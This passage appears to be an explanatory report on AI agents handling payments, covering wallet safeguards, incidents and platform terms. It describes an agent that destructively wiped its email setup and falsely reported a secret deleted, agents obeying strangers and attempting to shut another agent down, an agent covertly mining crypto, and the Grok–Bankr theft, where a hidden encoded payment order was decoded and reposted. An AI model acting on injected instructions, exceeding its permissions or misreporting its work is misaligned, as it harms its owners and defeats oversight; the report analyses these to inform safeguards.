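"Depends on the shop" means depending on the shop's security as well as its honesty. If someone steals the shop's key next year, an allowance the user forgot about could still be open.

To check their analysis, You and colleagues ran copies of the real contract code on their own machines. They tested nine kinds of violation, such as paying too much or too late, against 300 randomly generated mandates for each method. All 31,800 trials came out as predicted. The 300 results for any one combination were always identical, so they suggest treating the evidence as 106 checks rather than 31,800.

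The researchers also sampled 26,653 signed USDC payments of this type on Base between May and November 2026, and found that 98.7% had followed a route that lets anyone holding the signed message submit it. The recipient and amount are fixed, so someone who gets hold of the message cannot redirect the money, but they could disrupt or delay the payment. A careless seller might also count one payment towards two orders of the same price.

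Both problems could occur. When a payment went through, its message typically had 296 seconds left before it expired, and 0.6% of messages had more than 30 days left. In a subset of 20-second samples, 40.1% of payments overlapped with another that had the same payer, recipient and amount. Sellers can tell such payments apart by tracking the one-use numbers, but not by checking only the recipient and amount. You et al. measured how often payments were exposed in these ways and did not observe anyone exploiting them.

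Half of the payments were for about half a cent or less, and 99% were under a dollar. x402 on Base was mostly a way for software to buy small pieces of data, so the sample offers little evidence about $50 purchases. Nearly all the payments that the researchers could decode went through registered x402 facilitators. Coinbase's facilitator handled 92.5% of those, so a change in Coinbase's practices could affect most of this market.

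With MandateLock, the wallet calculates the one-use number from the terms of the mandate instead of picking it at random, so the seller can repeat the calculation and see which order the payment is for. The payment then passes through a small smart contract, which checks the terms, the time and the identity of the facilitator before forwarding the exact sum to the seller. In testing, the contract rejected all 10,800 attempts with altered terms and accepted the 233 attempts where the terms were intact and the timing and facilitator were correct.

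The extra step raises the cost of settling a payment from about $0.00072 to $0.00090. The increase is negligible on a $42 purchase, but for the median payment in the sample the fee would rise from 13% of the price to 16%. When the researchers tried MetaMask, a widely used crypto wallet, its approval screen displayed the address of the intermediate contract instead of the shop's. Until wallets also display the mandate, the repair makes the signature safer but gives the person approving it less information. Coinbase already has a similar payment system that also supports refunds, though it accounted for only 0.5% of the sample.

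*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that before signing an object, a wallet should work out everything the signed object would allow anyone to do, and refuse to sign if any of it breaks the mandate. A safe object has to fix who receives the money and limit both the total and when the money can move. The paper's program, Closure, tests these conditions in a few millionths of a second.

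They generated 2,130 payment objects, some correct and some faulty, and ran almost 63,000 short programs to see what each object permitted. In 1,680 cases it permitted something that the mandate did not. Ordinary checks missed many of these:

- Simulating the intended payment, which some wallets do before asking for a signature, passed 840 of the 1,680.
- The x402 facilitator's check passed 690 of the 780 faulty objects it applied to when the merchant wrote the requirements, and 120 when the requirements came from the user's mandate.
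- Comparing the displayed details and expiry date with the mandate, and then also applying a list of permitted addresses, still let through 265 objects.

Ninety of those 265 showed the correct payee, amount, token and blockchain, and an acceptable expiry date. In one case, a test program moved $285.09 to an outside address 30 days after the mandate expired. The rest had subtler faults, such as a retry that authorised the same payment twice. Closure rejected all 1,680 faulty objects and accepted all 450 sound ones.

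Closure got a perfect score, but the same team wrote both the program and the tests. The team tried to compensate by having an independent tool generate its own sequences of actions, and the tool found no violation in anything Closure had accepted. They also tried Closure in two simulated checkouts with the standard x402 software. In one, the buyer had approved 25 USDC for one shop and still had 75 USDC in the wallet. Closure refused a request for 26 USDC from that shop and another for 25 USDC from a different payee.

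These results don't give a failure rate for real wallets, because the researchers chose the faults and did not measure how often agents or merchants produce them. Closure also requires the mandate in a form that can be compared with a payment, with the shop given as an address and the $50 as a token amount. If the mandate itself is wrong, both repairs will still enforce it.

### ChatGPT Wallet and Coinbase for Agents

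OpenAI and Coinbase have made almost opposite choices about when the user approves an agent's spending. In ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face check. The card network issues a substitute card number only after this approval, so a deceived agent has no number to misuse beforehand. Each approval also leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, as Constantin reported.

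Coinbase for Agents lets users set a maximum for each order and for the total of all orders in any 24-hour period. Coinbase refuses any order that would exceed either limit. Setting a limit to zero pauses the agent's orders. The agent can read the limits but cannot change them. It also cannot withdraw money from Coinbase, apart from small payments to approved data providers, which makes it hard for a thief to profit directly.

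These limits restrict the size of orders but don't cap losses. A $500 daily limit lets an agent buy $500 of a bad investment every day, no matter how much it has already lost. Coinbase estimates an order's value when the agent submits it, so the final cost can be somewhat higher. Orders that close an existing position are exempt, which seems sensible because a cap could otherwise trap a user in a losing trade.

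The default settings may matter more than any of these details, because people who launch agents without technical knowledge are probably the least likely to look for the settings. ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to approve every purchase by default, while Coinbase for Agents doesn't limit the size of orders unless the user sets a limit.

Whether the assistant asks before trading depends partly on the model. When Coinbase tested its general connection, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed the order straight away. Claude's desktop app refused most orders that its web version placed. Weaker models sometimes picked the wrong product, such as trading the cryptocurrency ether against dollars when the user wanted to trade it against USDC. Coinbase recommends telling the agent to ask first, but this is again an instruction, and a model update could change how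 reliably the agent follows it.

The two designs may become more alike. In June 2026, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) described plans to let users set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. OpenAI expects to add "enhanced safeguards", including biometric checks and clear records of authorisation, once it lets people delegate whole purchases (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Visa expects most purchases to need a person's approval at first (Fortune, 2026).

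### Authority to spend and authority to judge

Wagman thinks requiring approval for every purchase will not and should not last. But she thinks the controls likely to replace it leave out something important, because "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge".

In one example, a family gives an agent $5,000 to book a holiday. The agent buys nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and picks a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment is within the budget, and every company delivers what the agent ordered. A spending cap, an expiry date, a list of reputable travel companies, MandateLock and Closure would all have allowed these bookings.

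Wagman proposes a more detailed mandate that would record the user's priorities, the compromises they accept and the situations in which the agent must check with them, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The merchant's agent and the payment provider could verify the relevant conditions without seeing all of the user's private instructions.

The same holiday also supports the case for keeping per-purchase approval. It involves perhaps three bookings, and a parent who looked at the flight dates before touching the fingerprint sensor would probably have caught the worst mistake. Checking takes a minute, while a mistake found afterwards may cost the price of the flights. With crypto payments there may be nobody to ask for a refund, since a settled x402 payment is irreversible. A user who approves each purchase also doesn't have to foresee every way a holiday could go wrong, which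 writing a detailed mandate would require.

Requiring a user to approve each purchase works much less well as the number of purchases grows. A user asked to approve a thousand half-cent payments for data won't inspect each one and will soon approve anything. For these payments, a small prepaid balance is a better safeguard than approval. It seems reasonable to require approval for purchases that are large or hard to reverse, much as Fireblocks lets companies do for large sums, and to rely on caps for the rest.

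Wagman's own proposal is close to per-purchase approval, but only for some purchases: the agent must ask before buying anything nonrefundable. The remaining difficulty is who decides whether a purchase is nonrefundable. If the agent decides, it can make a mistake and buy without asking. A payment provider could decide instead if airlines labelled their fares in a standard way that software could check. It is harder to imagine a standard label for judgments such as whether a hotel is close enough to the beach.

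## What has gone wrong

On 4 May 2026 a thief took 3 billion tokens from a crypto wallet tied to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X, without stealing a password or private key. Grok wrote an order to pay, and Bankr, the chat-based trading service, carried it out without asking anyone to approve it.

### The Grok and Bankr theft

Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Nobody at xAI administered the wallet, according to Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer. Bankr's software followed instructions in the posts from Grok's account.

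The thief seems to have started by expanding what the wallet could do. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the thief sent the wallet a Bankr club membership, an NFT (a one-of-a-kind crypto token) that switched on Bankr's full transfer features. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports instead that the thief found a membership already in the wallet. If BeInCrypto is right, a stranger could expand a wallet's powers by sending it a membership, because the recipient of a blockchain transfer doesn't have to accept it.

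Next, the thief showed Grok a public message with a hidden payment order. Grok worked out the hidden text and published it in a reply addressed to Bankr's account. Bankr treated the reply as an instruction from the wallet's owner and sent the DRB tokens to the thief. The thief moved them to a second wallet and sold them. The thief's X profile disappeared within minutes of the transfer.

Estimates of the tokens' value range from $150,000 to $200,000 (see the OECD's AI incident monitor entry, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*). BeInCrypto puts it at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. The remaining 20% is worth about $35,000 on BeInCrypto's valuation.

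Some reports described the missing share as an informal "bug bounty", a reward that companies pay to people who report security flaws. A group called the DRB Task Force disagreed and called the case outright theft. It said the thief offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If so, most of the money came back because the thief feared exposure.

### What each company controlled

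xAI controlled Grok's model and what its account published. It could have checked decoded text before posting it, or removed anything that looked like a command to other software. Bankr controlled the permissions on the wallet and the software that turned posts into transfers. In CryptoSlate's view, a list of approved recipients, a spending limit or a request for human confirmation would have changed the outcome at that stage.

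Bankr said publicly that the wallet belonged to whoever controlled Grok's X account and that "Bankr doesn't custody it or hold keys". The claim about keys may well be accurate, since services like this often leave keys to a specialist provider. But Bankr could still cause a transfer, and a company whose software can get a signature whenever it requests one has little need for the key. The thief never controlled Grok's account and needed only to influence one of its replies. Whether the law would treat Bankr as the wallet's custodian is a separate question.

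Bankr had foreseen this kind of attack. An earlier version of its agent ignored replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing harmful instructions to another. The developers left this safeguard out when they rewrote the agent. Bankr has since added a stricter block on Grok's account.

Other wallet owners can now turn off actions triggered by X replies, restrict what their API keys permit and limit which internet addresses can use those keys. These controls are optional, so they only help if a wallet's owner knows about them, and Grok's wallet had no such owner. When a service creates a wallet automatically, the wallet's security probably depends entirely on the default settings.

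It is not obvious who lost the money. The tokens had been in a wallet tied to xAI's chatbot, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists DRB holders among the people harmed, and Bankr proposed to settle the missing 20% with them.

### The breach of 14 Bankr wallets

Later in May, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that Bankr halted transactions, promised to reimburse the affected users in full and was still investigating. Bankr had not yet explained how the attacker got in, so the breach may have had nothing to do with AI.

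Bankr's response showed that it could stop transactions across its service, which is a good deal of power for a company that had said, at most three weeks earlier, that it had no custody. It also promised to cover the cost, whereas in the Grok case it had described the wallet as the account holder's.

### Lobstar Wilde

The AI agent Lobstar Wilde gave its tokens away rather than losing them to theft. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built it on OpenClaw in February 2026 and gave it $50,000 in SOL, with instructions to turn this into $1 million and make no mistakes. The agent had an X account, access to trading services and files describing its personality that it could edit. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash advised other developers to shape an agent's motivations instead of telling it what not to do.

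Strangers soon created a token, LOBSTAR, named after the agent, and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began to tip people who asked for help, usually adding an insult. On 22 February an X user asked for 4 SOL, a little over $300, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent 52.4 million LOBSTAR, its entire holding.

Pash later explained how this happened. The agent's session had crashed because the name of one of its tools was too long, and the crash prevented the software from saving what the agent had learned in conversation. After the restart, the agent still had its personality and long-term notes, and it inferred from them that it regularly bought tokens and gave them to people. But it had no record that it already owned a large number. It bought a small amount for the tip, checked its balance, concluded that it had just bought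 all 52 million tokens it saw there, and sent them.

A rival explanation spread faster. An X user suggested that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens but misplaced the decimal point. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives this version as fact. Pash's account seems more likely, because it would be a strange coincidence if multiplying the intended tip by a thousand gave the wallet's entire balance.

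The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the loss to a misread request, but according to Pash, the agent understood the request well enough and was wrong about its own finances. Being better at reading posts would therefore not have prevented the mistake, but a program that compared the balance before and after the purchase would have caught it.

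Reports also differ on how much the agent gave away, because they value nearly the same number of tokens at different prices.

| Reported value | Where the figure comes from | Implied price per token |
|---|---|---|
| Almost $550,000 | The higher market price after the story spread | About 1.05 cents |
| About $441,000 | The market price that most reports used for the time of the transfer | About 0.84 cents |
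| About $250,000 | The agent's own post admitting the mistake | About 0.48 cents |
| About $40,000 | What the recipient got by selling everything within about 15 minutes | About 0.08 cents |

LOBSTAR's price was moving quickly. HodlFM records it at anywhere from 0.38 to 1.1 cents, which explains the first three figures, including the quarter of a million dollars in Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). The $40,000 is much lower because there were few buyers and each sale pushed the price down, as in the example of Dana's token. An agent in a hurry to sell would have faced the same market, so $40,000 is probably the best guide to what the tokens could have bought that afternoon.

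Publicity from the mistake also brought in traders, whose trades generated fees for the agent. By the end of the weekend, its wallet reportedly held more than $300,000. Some traders suspected a stunt, though nobody has produced evidence of one. Even an honest operator has less reason to prevent spectacular errors if the publicity generates fees.

### AIXBT

AIXBT, a crypto market commentary agent associated with Virtuals, lost about 55.5 ETH (the Ethereum blockchain's currency), worth roughly $106,200, on 18 March 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an attacker got into the agent's control panel at 2 a.m. and queued two fraudulent prompts to make it send the money.

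In The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the agent's maintainer attributes the loss to a breach of the dashboard, which the team then suspended and moved to new keys. Marino and Juels count the incident as a "command injection attack", which makes it sound as if someone had talked the agent into paying. Prompts did trigger the transfer, but they came through the operators' own dashboard, so a model that ignored every suspicious post on X would still have followed them.

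The maintainer had some reason to prefer this version of events, because a stolen login does less damage to an agent's reputation than a model that is easily tricked. Still, the team responded by changing the keys and closing the dashboard, which fits a stolen login and would make little sense if the model had been tricked.

### Six agents in a laboratory

These incidents became public because people could see the money disappear. To find failures earlier, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026) gave 20 AI researchers access to six agents in February 2026 and two weeks to try to break them.

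The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own isolated virtual machine. They had email accounts and could talk to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service. They could also run commands on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but the researchers mostly approached the agents as strangers. The experiment did not involve wallets, but Dana's agent has a similar inbox and also gets messages from the public.

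Strangers could easily get agents to follow their orders. Two agents carried out most of what a non-owner asked, including running commands and transferring files, and refused mainly when a request looked obviously suspicious. Another agent, Ash, gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that were unrelated to that person. A fourth refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but disclosed the number when asked for the email's contents.

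A researcher impersonated Ash's owner by adopting the owner's display name. In a channel where Ash already knew the researcher, it compared account numbers and refused to comply. In a new private channel, Ash checked only the name, then deleted its own memory files and accepted a new administrator. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on every other service where the agent might receive a message.

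One researcher gained more lasting control over Ash by persuading it to adopt a written "constitution" that the researcher could keep editing from outside. Ash obeyed rules that the researcher added later. It removed people from the chat server, tried to get another agent to shut down and, without being asked, shared the document with a different agent. In a separate test, a researcher posing as the owner got Ash to email its entire contact list a false accusation about a named person.

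Other failures involved less deception. Someone other than Ash's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so when the person kept pressing, it wiped its entire local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. An operator who relies on an agent's reports could easily miss such a failure, or a false report that the agent had received a refund.

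Two agents told to answer each other's messages did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). That many tokens cost little, but the agents had set no end to the exchange, and one had scheduled a program to check for new messages indefinitely.

The agents also resisted many attacks. One refused encoded instructions, instructions inside images and more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. It decoded the hidden text, recognised an attack and did not pass it on. In the theft from Grok's wallet, by contrast, publishing the decoded text was enough to cause the loss. A model can cause harm by repeating an instruction where other software will follow it, even if the model itself declines to act on it.

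*Agents of Chaos* collects examples and does not estimate how often agents fail. The researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and they gave the agents far more freedom than a cautious launchpad would. Newer models would probably avoid some of the mistakes, but better judgement may not be enough to prevent impersonation, because an agent in a fresh conversation needs reliable evidence of who is writing to it.

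### Sorting the cases by cause

Marino and Juels also mention an incident at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Researchers there discovered that an agent they were developing had, without being told to, opened hidden network connections to mine crypto, earning it by supplying computing power.

| Case | Main cause | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok and Bankr | Deception by an outsider | Security failure: Bankr's rewrite left out a safeguard |
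| 14 Bankr wallets | Probably an ordinary security failure | Unknown while Bankr was investigating |
| Lobstar Wilde | Model error | Operator error: nothing outside the model stopped an enormous tip |
| AIXBT | Ordinary security failure | The agent obeyed anything that came through the control panel |
| Ash's false owner and planted rules | Deception by an outsider | Operator error: very broad permissions |
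| Ash's email reset | Model error | Pressure from an outsider and a missing tool |
| Alibaba's agent | Model error, in the form of a goal that nobody gave it | Access to a network and computing power |

The table has no case of an operator deliberately setting up an agent to do harm, but this doesn't show that such misuse is rare. Pash published an explanation of what went wrong, and Bankr had to answer to angry token holders, whereas a fraudster whose agent works as intended has no reason to disclose that an agent was involved.

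Most of the cases also have more than one cause, and one is often easier to fix than the others. Bankr could restore its block on Grok's replies as soon as it noticed the block was missing, whereas language models may remain vulnerable to deception for years. Pash could have required his approval for large transfers, even though he could not have predicted that a long tool name would make the agent lose track of its balance.

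### Does crypto create new kinds of harm?

Marino and Juels see incidents like these as early signs of something worse. They argue that agents with access to crypto can cause harm in three ways that do not arise with ordinary money, and they call these autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

Autonomy here means that people may be unable to stop an agent that avoids exchanges and similar firms, or to undo what it has done. If an agent publishes a harmful smart contract, the contract keeps running even after someone switches the agent off. Anonymity means that investigators may be unable to trace a harmful payment to a particular agent, or even tell that an agent made it, so an agent raising money for a harmful purpose would look like any other trader.

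Because smart contracts pay out automatically, a property called automaticity, a supplier or accomplice hired by an agent does not have to trust it and may not know that it is an AI agent. Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to increase its crypto by any means it likes. The agent starts a pyramid scheme in a smart contract and uses the proceeds to offer rewards for crimes. The scheme continues to attract victims after the agent is gone.

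The cases support part of the argument about autonomy. Nobody reversed the transfers from Grok, Lobstar Wilde or AIXBT, and funds came back only when the recipient agreed to return them. But the agents were easy to stop. Pash could restart Lobstar Wilde, AIXBT's team could close its dashboard, and Bankr could block Grok. Marino and Juels worry most about agents that run on decentralised networks without a single host, and none of these agents did.

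In these cases, anonymity was mainly a problem with people rather than agents. The agents that had paid were easy to identify because they were minor celebrities on X. The thief in the Grok case tried to hide, but the DRB community apparently found him. The public ledger also let onlookers watch the sale of Lobstar Wilde's tokens almost as it happened. However, this is weak evidence against Marino and Juels, because their claim is partly about harms that nobody connects with an agent, and those would never reach an incident database.

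None of these cases is an example of automaticity. Virtuals uses smart contracts to guarantee payment between agents, but no agent in these cases used them to recruit anyone to cause harm.

### The objection that only the executor is new

Marino and Juels acknowledge the objection that these could be well-known crypto harms, now carried out by AI agents. People have been sending crypto to the wrong address and losing it to thieves and pyramid schemes for as long as crypto has existed. Marino and Juels reply that the new harms come from combining crypto with AI agents, because agents make errors, can operate on a huge scale, and may pursue goals that nobody intended and acquire dangerous abilities along the way.

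The objection fits the AIXBT case almost perfectly. Someone broke into a control panel and emptied a wallet, and much the same thing could have happened with an ordinary trading program. The Lobstar Wilde case fits badly because, although people do send the wrong amount, a person who found 52 million unexplained tokens would probably wonder where they came from before giving them to a stranger. The Grok theft is also hard to describe as an old crime. Criminals have long forged payment orders, but here a chatbot wrote the order from its real account while answering a question.

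The language models introduced the new element in both cases. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* made comparable mistakes without any crypto, taking orders from strangers and acting on false beliefs about their own situation. Crypto made the payments irreversible, which has been true of it since about the start of Bitcoin. So far, the incidents seem to combine a new source of mistakes with an old difficulty in undoing them, which is a real danger but not a new category of harm.

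The Alibaba agent is the best evidence for the larger claim. It sought resources that nobody had asked it to acquire, and crypto suits that purpose because an agent can earn and hold it without a bank account. Its developers caught it, but Marino and Juels are mostly concerned with agents that nobody is watching as closely.

### Would the proposed safeguards have worked?

Marino and Juels recommend testing agents before release for willingness to do harm with crypto and ability to learn to use it unaided. They also propose limits on funding and spending, wallets that require a human's signature as well as the agent's, reversible transactions, and kill switches for smart contracts. Under their proposals, wallet providers and exchanges would monitor agents' accounts, and services that can freeze funds, such as some stablecoin issuers, could require proof of human approval for unusual payments.

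| Safeguard | Grok and Bankr | Lobstar Wilde | AIXBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Only if someone tested Grok and Bankr together | Unlikely, unless the tests included a crash | No, because the intruder used the operators' panel |
| Spending limit | Would have reduced the loss | Would have reduced the loss | Would have helped if the panel could not change the limit |
| Human signature | Would have blocked the transfer, since xAI had nobody to sign | Would probably have caught the error | Would have helped if the signer did not use the panel |
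| Reversible transaction | Would have helped if someone acted quickly | Would have helped if someone acted quickly | Would have helped if someone acted quickly |
| Freezing by a stablecoin issuer | No, because DRB is not a stablecoin | No, because LOBSTAR is not a stablecoin | No, because ETH is not a stablecoin |
| Smart contract kill switch | No harmful contract to stop | No harmful contract to stop | No harmful contract to stop |

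The simplest measures work best. A limit or a required human signature works whatever the cause of a bad payment, provided that neither the agent nor its control panel can override it. A spending limit requires a price for each token, which is a problem when a token's quoted value can be ten times what a sale would bring in. A cap on the number of tokens, or on the share of the wallet, that can leave in one day would avoid this.

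Testing agents separately seems to be a limited safeguard. Grok could have passed any test of its willingness to steal, and Bankr's agent could have passed a test of whether it follows its owner's orders. The failure appeared when each treated the other's text as harmless or authoritative, and no single developer was responsible for testing the two together.

Reversible payments would be the most powerful remedy, but they are less useful when the recipient sells quickly. The recipient of Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them in about 15 minutes. Reversing the gift after that would mean taking the tokens from the buyers, who had presumably done nothing wrong. A short delay before large transfers become final would avoid this, but honest sellers would have to wait.

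Marino and Juels want these restrictions to apply to agents but not to people's wallets, because they expect crypto users to reject anything broader. This is hard to reconcile with their point about anonymity, since the ledger does not show which wallets belong to agents. Bankr and Virtuals know which of their own wallets do, and could apply special rules to them. But a fraudster who runs ElizaOS on a laptop can create an ordinary wallet without disclosing that an agent uses it.

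## What platform terms say about responsibility

After the Grok theft, Bankr argued that the wallet belonged to whoever controlled Grok's X account. Companies that serve agents often include a similar idea in their terms of service. Moltbook adopted one of the bluntest versions in March 2026. Two months earlier, its terms had given agents part of the responsibility.

### Moltbook before and after Meta's purchase

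Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated in January, made AI agents responsible for the content they posted and their human owners responsible for monitoring and managing them. Owners claimed an agent by signing in through X, and each X account could claim only one. Users also agreed not to abuse the service or use it for malicious purposes.

Making the agents responsible seems to have achieved little, since an agent has no money of its own and nobody can sue it. The owner's duty to monitor the agent was more useful but vague. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posing as the owner got the agent Ash to email a false accusation to its whole contact list. If Ash had posted the accusation on Moltbook overnight, its owner could have argued that checking the account every morning counted as monitoring.

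Meta bought Moltbook in March, and new terms followed within days. Business Insider reported them on 16 March, according to DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site. Users now agree to be "solely responsible" for their agents and for "any actions or omissions" of those agents. Shapiro quotes this clause, which Moltbook printed in bold capitals, in *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. As quoted, it has no exception for acts the user did not intend, so Ash's owner would have to answer for the accusation even though a stranger tricked the agent into making it.

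Moltbook's stated reason for holding users responsible for their AI agents is that agents have no "legal eligibility" on its service. That explains why the agent can't be the responsible party, but not why the user should carry the responsibility alone, when Moltbook also decides what agents can post and which strangers can reach them.

The new terms also set a minimum age of 13, though reports differ on whether younger children can join with a parent's consent. In most of the United States, people under 18 can cancel most contracts they make, so the responsibility clause is probably hardest to enforce against the youngest users.

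Under another new clause, Moltbook does not guarantee that content from agents is accurate, complete or reliable, and users agree not to let that content replace their own judgement. This is a normal request to make of human readers, but agents do much of the reading on Moltbook, and an owner may never see the post that misled their agent.

### What a ChatGPT Wallet user approves

OpenAI ties the user's responsibility for a ChatGPT Wallet purchase to a screen shown before each purchase. The screen lists the merchant, the items, the total, the card, the delivery details and the terms of any recurring charge. The Wallet terms limit the user's approval to those details, according to Park (2026), *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*, a post on a Korean developers' forum. If something important changes before payment, the agent has to ask for approval again.

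In OpenAI's demonstration video, a user asks for a gift costing around $100. The agent proposes a set of herbs at $59.97 before tax and requests approval for a total of $66.30. If the price then rose to $90, the agent would presumably need a new approval, even though $90 is still within the user's budget. The user therefore accepts responsibility for one purchase they have seen, which is much less than a Moltbook user accepts.

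The merchant remains the seller and handles refunds and cancellations, while the card issuer handles disputes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives a defective item as an example of a dispute the card's existing protections would cover. If the herbs arrive in good condition but the recipient hates herbs, the user depends on the merchant's returns policy. Wagman thinks existing dispute procedures may sometimes offer a remedy when the agent's judgement was at fault, but they don't provide a clear rule.

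Refunds could also be a problem. The substitute card has its own number, so the last four digits on the receipt may not match the user's real card, and a shop that looks up orders by those digits might not find the purchase. The approval record should help.

Banks do much of the identity checking. Wallet users must be at least 18 and add a credit card issued in the United States; debit and virtual cards are not accepted. The card's issuer can ask for a code or an approval in its own app, and Chase always requires the approval. When the phone checks the user's face or fingerprint, OpenAI does not receive that data. Relying on banks is a cheap way to establish that a real, identifiable person is behind the agent, but a launchpad that accepts only crypto cannot use this method.

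ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, reports that OpenAI's general consumer terms, effective 1 January 2026, require users to take disputes to individual arbitration and bar them from joining class actions. Arbitration is a private hearing that replaces a court case. Users must also cover costs that arise from their content or from breaking OpenAI's policies. Wallet is a feature of ChatGPT, so these conditions probably apply to it unless the Wallet terms change them.

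The ban on class actions matters more for agents than for most products. If a model update caused an agent to choose the wrong shoe size for 100,000 people, each might lose $40, and hardly anyone would go to arbitration over that. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account. But many people who will use Wallet opened their ChatGPT accounts years before it existed, so their 30 days probably ended before they had reason to think about an agent's mistakes.

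Once OpenAI lets users delegate purchases in advance, no screen would show the particular purchase, so the rule that ties approval to a screen would have to change. The Wallet terms would then need a new way to separate the user's mistakes from the agent's.

### Wallet providers, exchanges and launchpads

Circle's terms are closer to Moltbook's. Under Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use*, dated 11 May 2026, the user is solely responsible for every transaction made through Circle's command-line program with the user's credentials, including those started by "any automated system, AI Agent, or third-party software". In the AIXBT case, an intruder used the operators' dashboard to make the agent pay. If that had happened to a Circle customer, the customer would apparently have borne the loss, because the agent's software had used valid credentials.

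Some US customers reach Coinbase through an app made by another firm, which Coinbase calls the "Provider". Its terms for these customers make the Provider solely responsible for the Provider's own app, disclosures and customer service. Coinbase can also amend the terms by posting a new version on its website. That is common practice, but a person whose software trades unattended for months has less reason to visit the site and notice the change.

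*Coinbase for Agents Brings Advanced AI Trading and Payment Solutions* (Miller, 2026) describes Coinbase for Agents as an extension of Coinbase's Developer Platform. Coinbase's *Legal and Privacy* page lists separate terms and a separate arbitration agreement for that platform, alongside a prohibited use policy. A customer with a complaint about an agent's trade would first have to work out whether it falls under those documents, the ones for ordinary account holders, or both.

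Bankr lets an AI assistant handle sign-up and gives it instructions, which Agent Skills' *Bankr* reproduces. The assistant emails the user a one-time code, then asks in a single message for the code, acceptance of the terms and a list of preferences, to avoid "unnecessary back-and-forth". It must not accept the terms until the user has explicitly agreed, and sign-up fails for new users unless the assistant reports acceptance.

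This is better than skipping the question, but the software can check only that the assistant reported an acceptance, and it relies on the model following its instructions to get that acceptance from a person. Users are also less likely to read the contract carefully when it comes with a code they are in a hurry to enter. Bankr's default settings are stricter about money, since the connection can only read information until the user allows transactions.

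It is hard to say who could have accepted any terms for Grok's wallet. In a marketing article about Bankr, Privy says that Grok itself prompted Bankr to create the wallet, and then launched the DRB token, while answering a question on X. Nobody at xAI administered the wallet. If nobody accepted the terms for it, they can't settle who bears a loss.

The crypto exchange Kraken says in a risk disclosure that multiple people can "co-own" agents on Virtuals, but Virtuals treats the creator as the wallet's only owner. If responsibility followed ownership of the agent, Ben and Chloe might share the blame for a post by Dana's agent because they bought its token. That would be unfair, since they have no say in what the agent posts and, by default, no right to its earnings. Responsibility should probably follow control instead, but then Dana would bear all of it.

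| Service | Who answers for the agent | Who can sign up |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, January 2026 | The agent for its posts, and the owner for monitoring it | Anyone who claims an agent through an X account |
| Moltbook, March 2026 | The user alone | People aged 13 or over with an X account |
| Circle's agent platform, May 2026 | The user alone, for anything done with the user's credentials | Adults who can make a binding contract |
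| Bankr, May 2026 | The holder of the linked X account, according to Bankr's statement after the Grok theft | Through an assistant, anyone who can receive an emailed code and accept the terms |
| ChatGPT Wallet, November 2026 | The user for the purchase shown on screen, the merchant for refunds and the card issuer for disputes | US Pro subscribers aged 18 or over with a US credit card |

### Model developers' rules

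A model developer's rules apply most directly to an agent that runs on the developer's own service. OpenAI lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and connect them to outside services through "actions". OpenAI's *Service terms* make the builder responsible for ensuring that each action follows OpenAI's rules. OpenAI can remove a GPT at any time, for any reason and without notice. This lets it act within minutes of a complaint, but an honest builder could lose a working product just as quickly.

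OpenAI also has *Commerce policies* for businesses that sell through ChatGPT. These forbid merchants to impersonate a business or brand, misrepresent products or use fake reviews. They also exclude sales of crypto and NFTs, so Dana could not sell the agent's token there. But the policies cover only what merchants do inside ChatGPT. If Dana's agent posed as a famous design studio on X, OpenAI would have to rely on its general usage policies.

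The same limit applies to payments. A launchpad that buys only the model connects its own payment tool and decides when a purchase needs approval. Two agents running on the same model could therefore have different rules, so that one needs a fingerprint to buy a $10 book while the other can spend its whole balance without approval.

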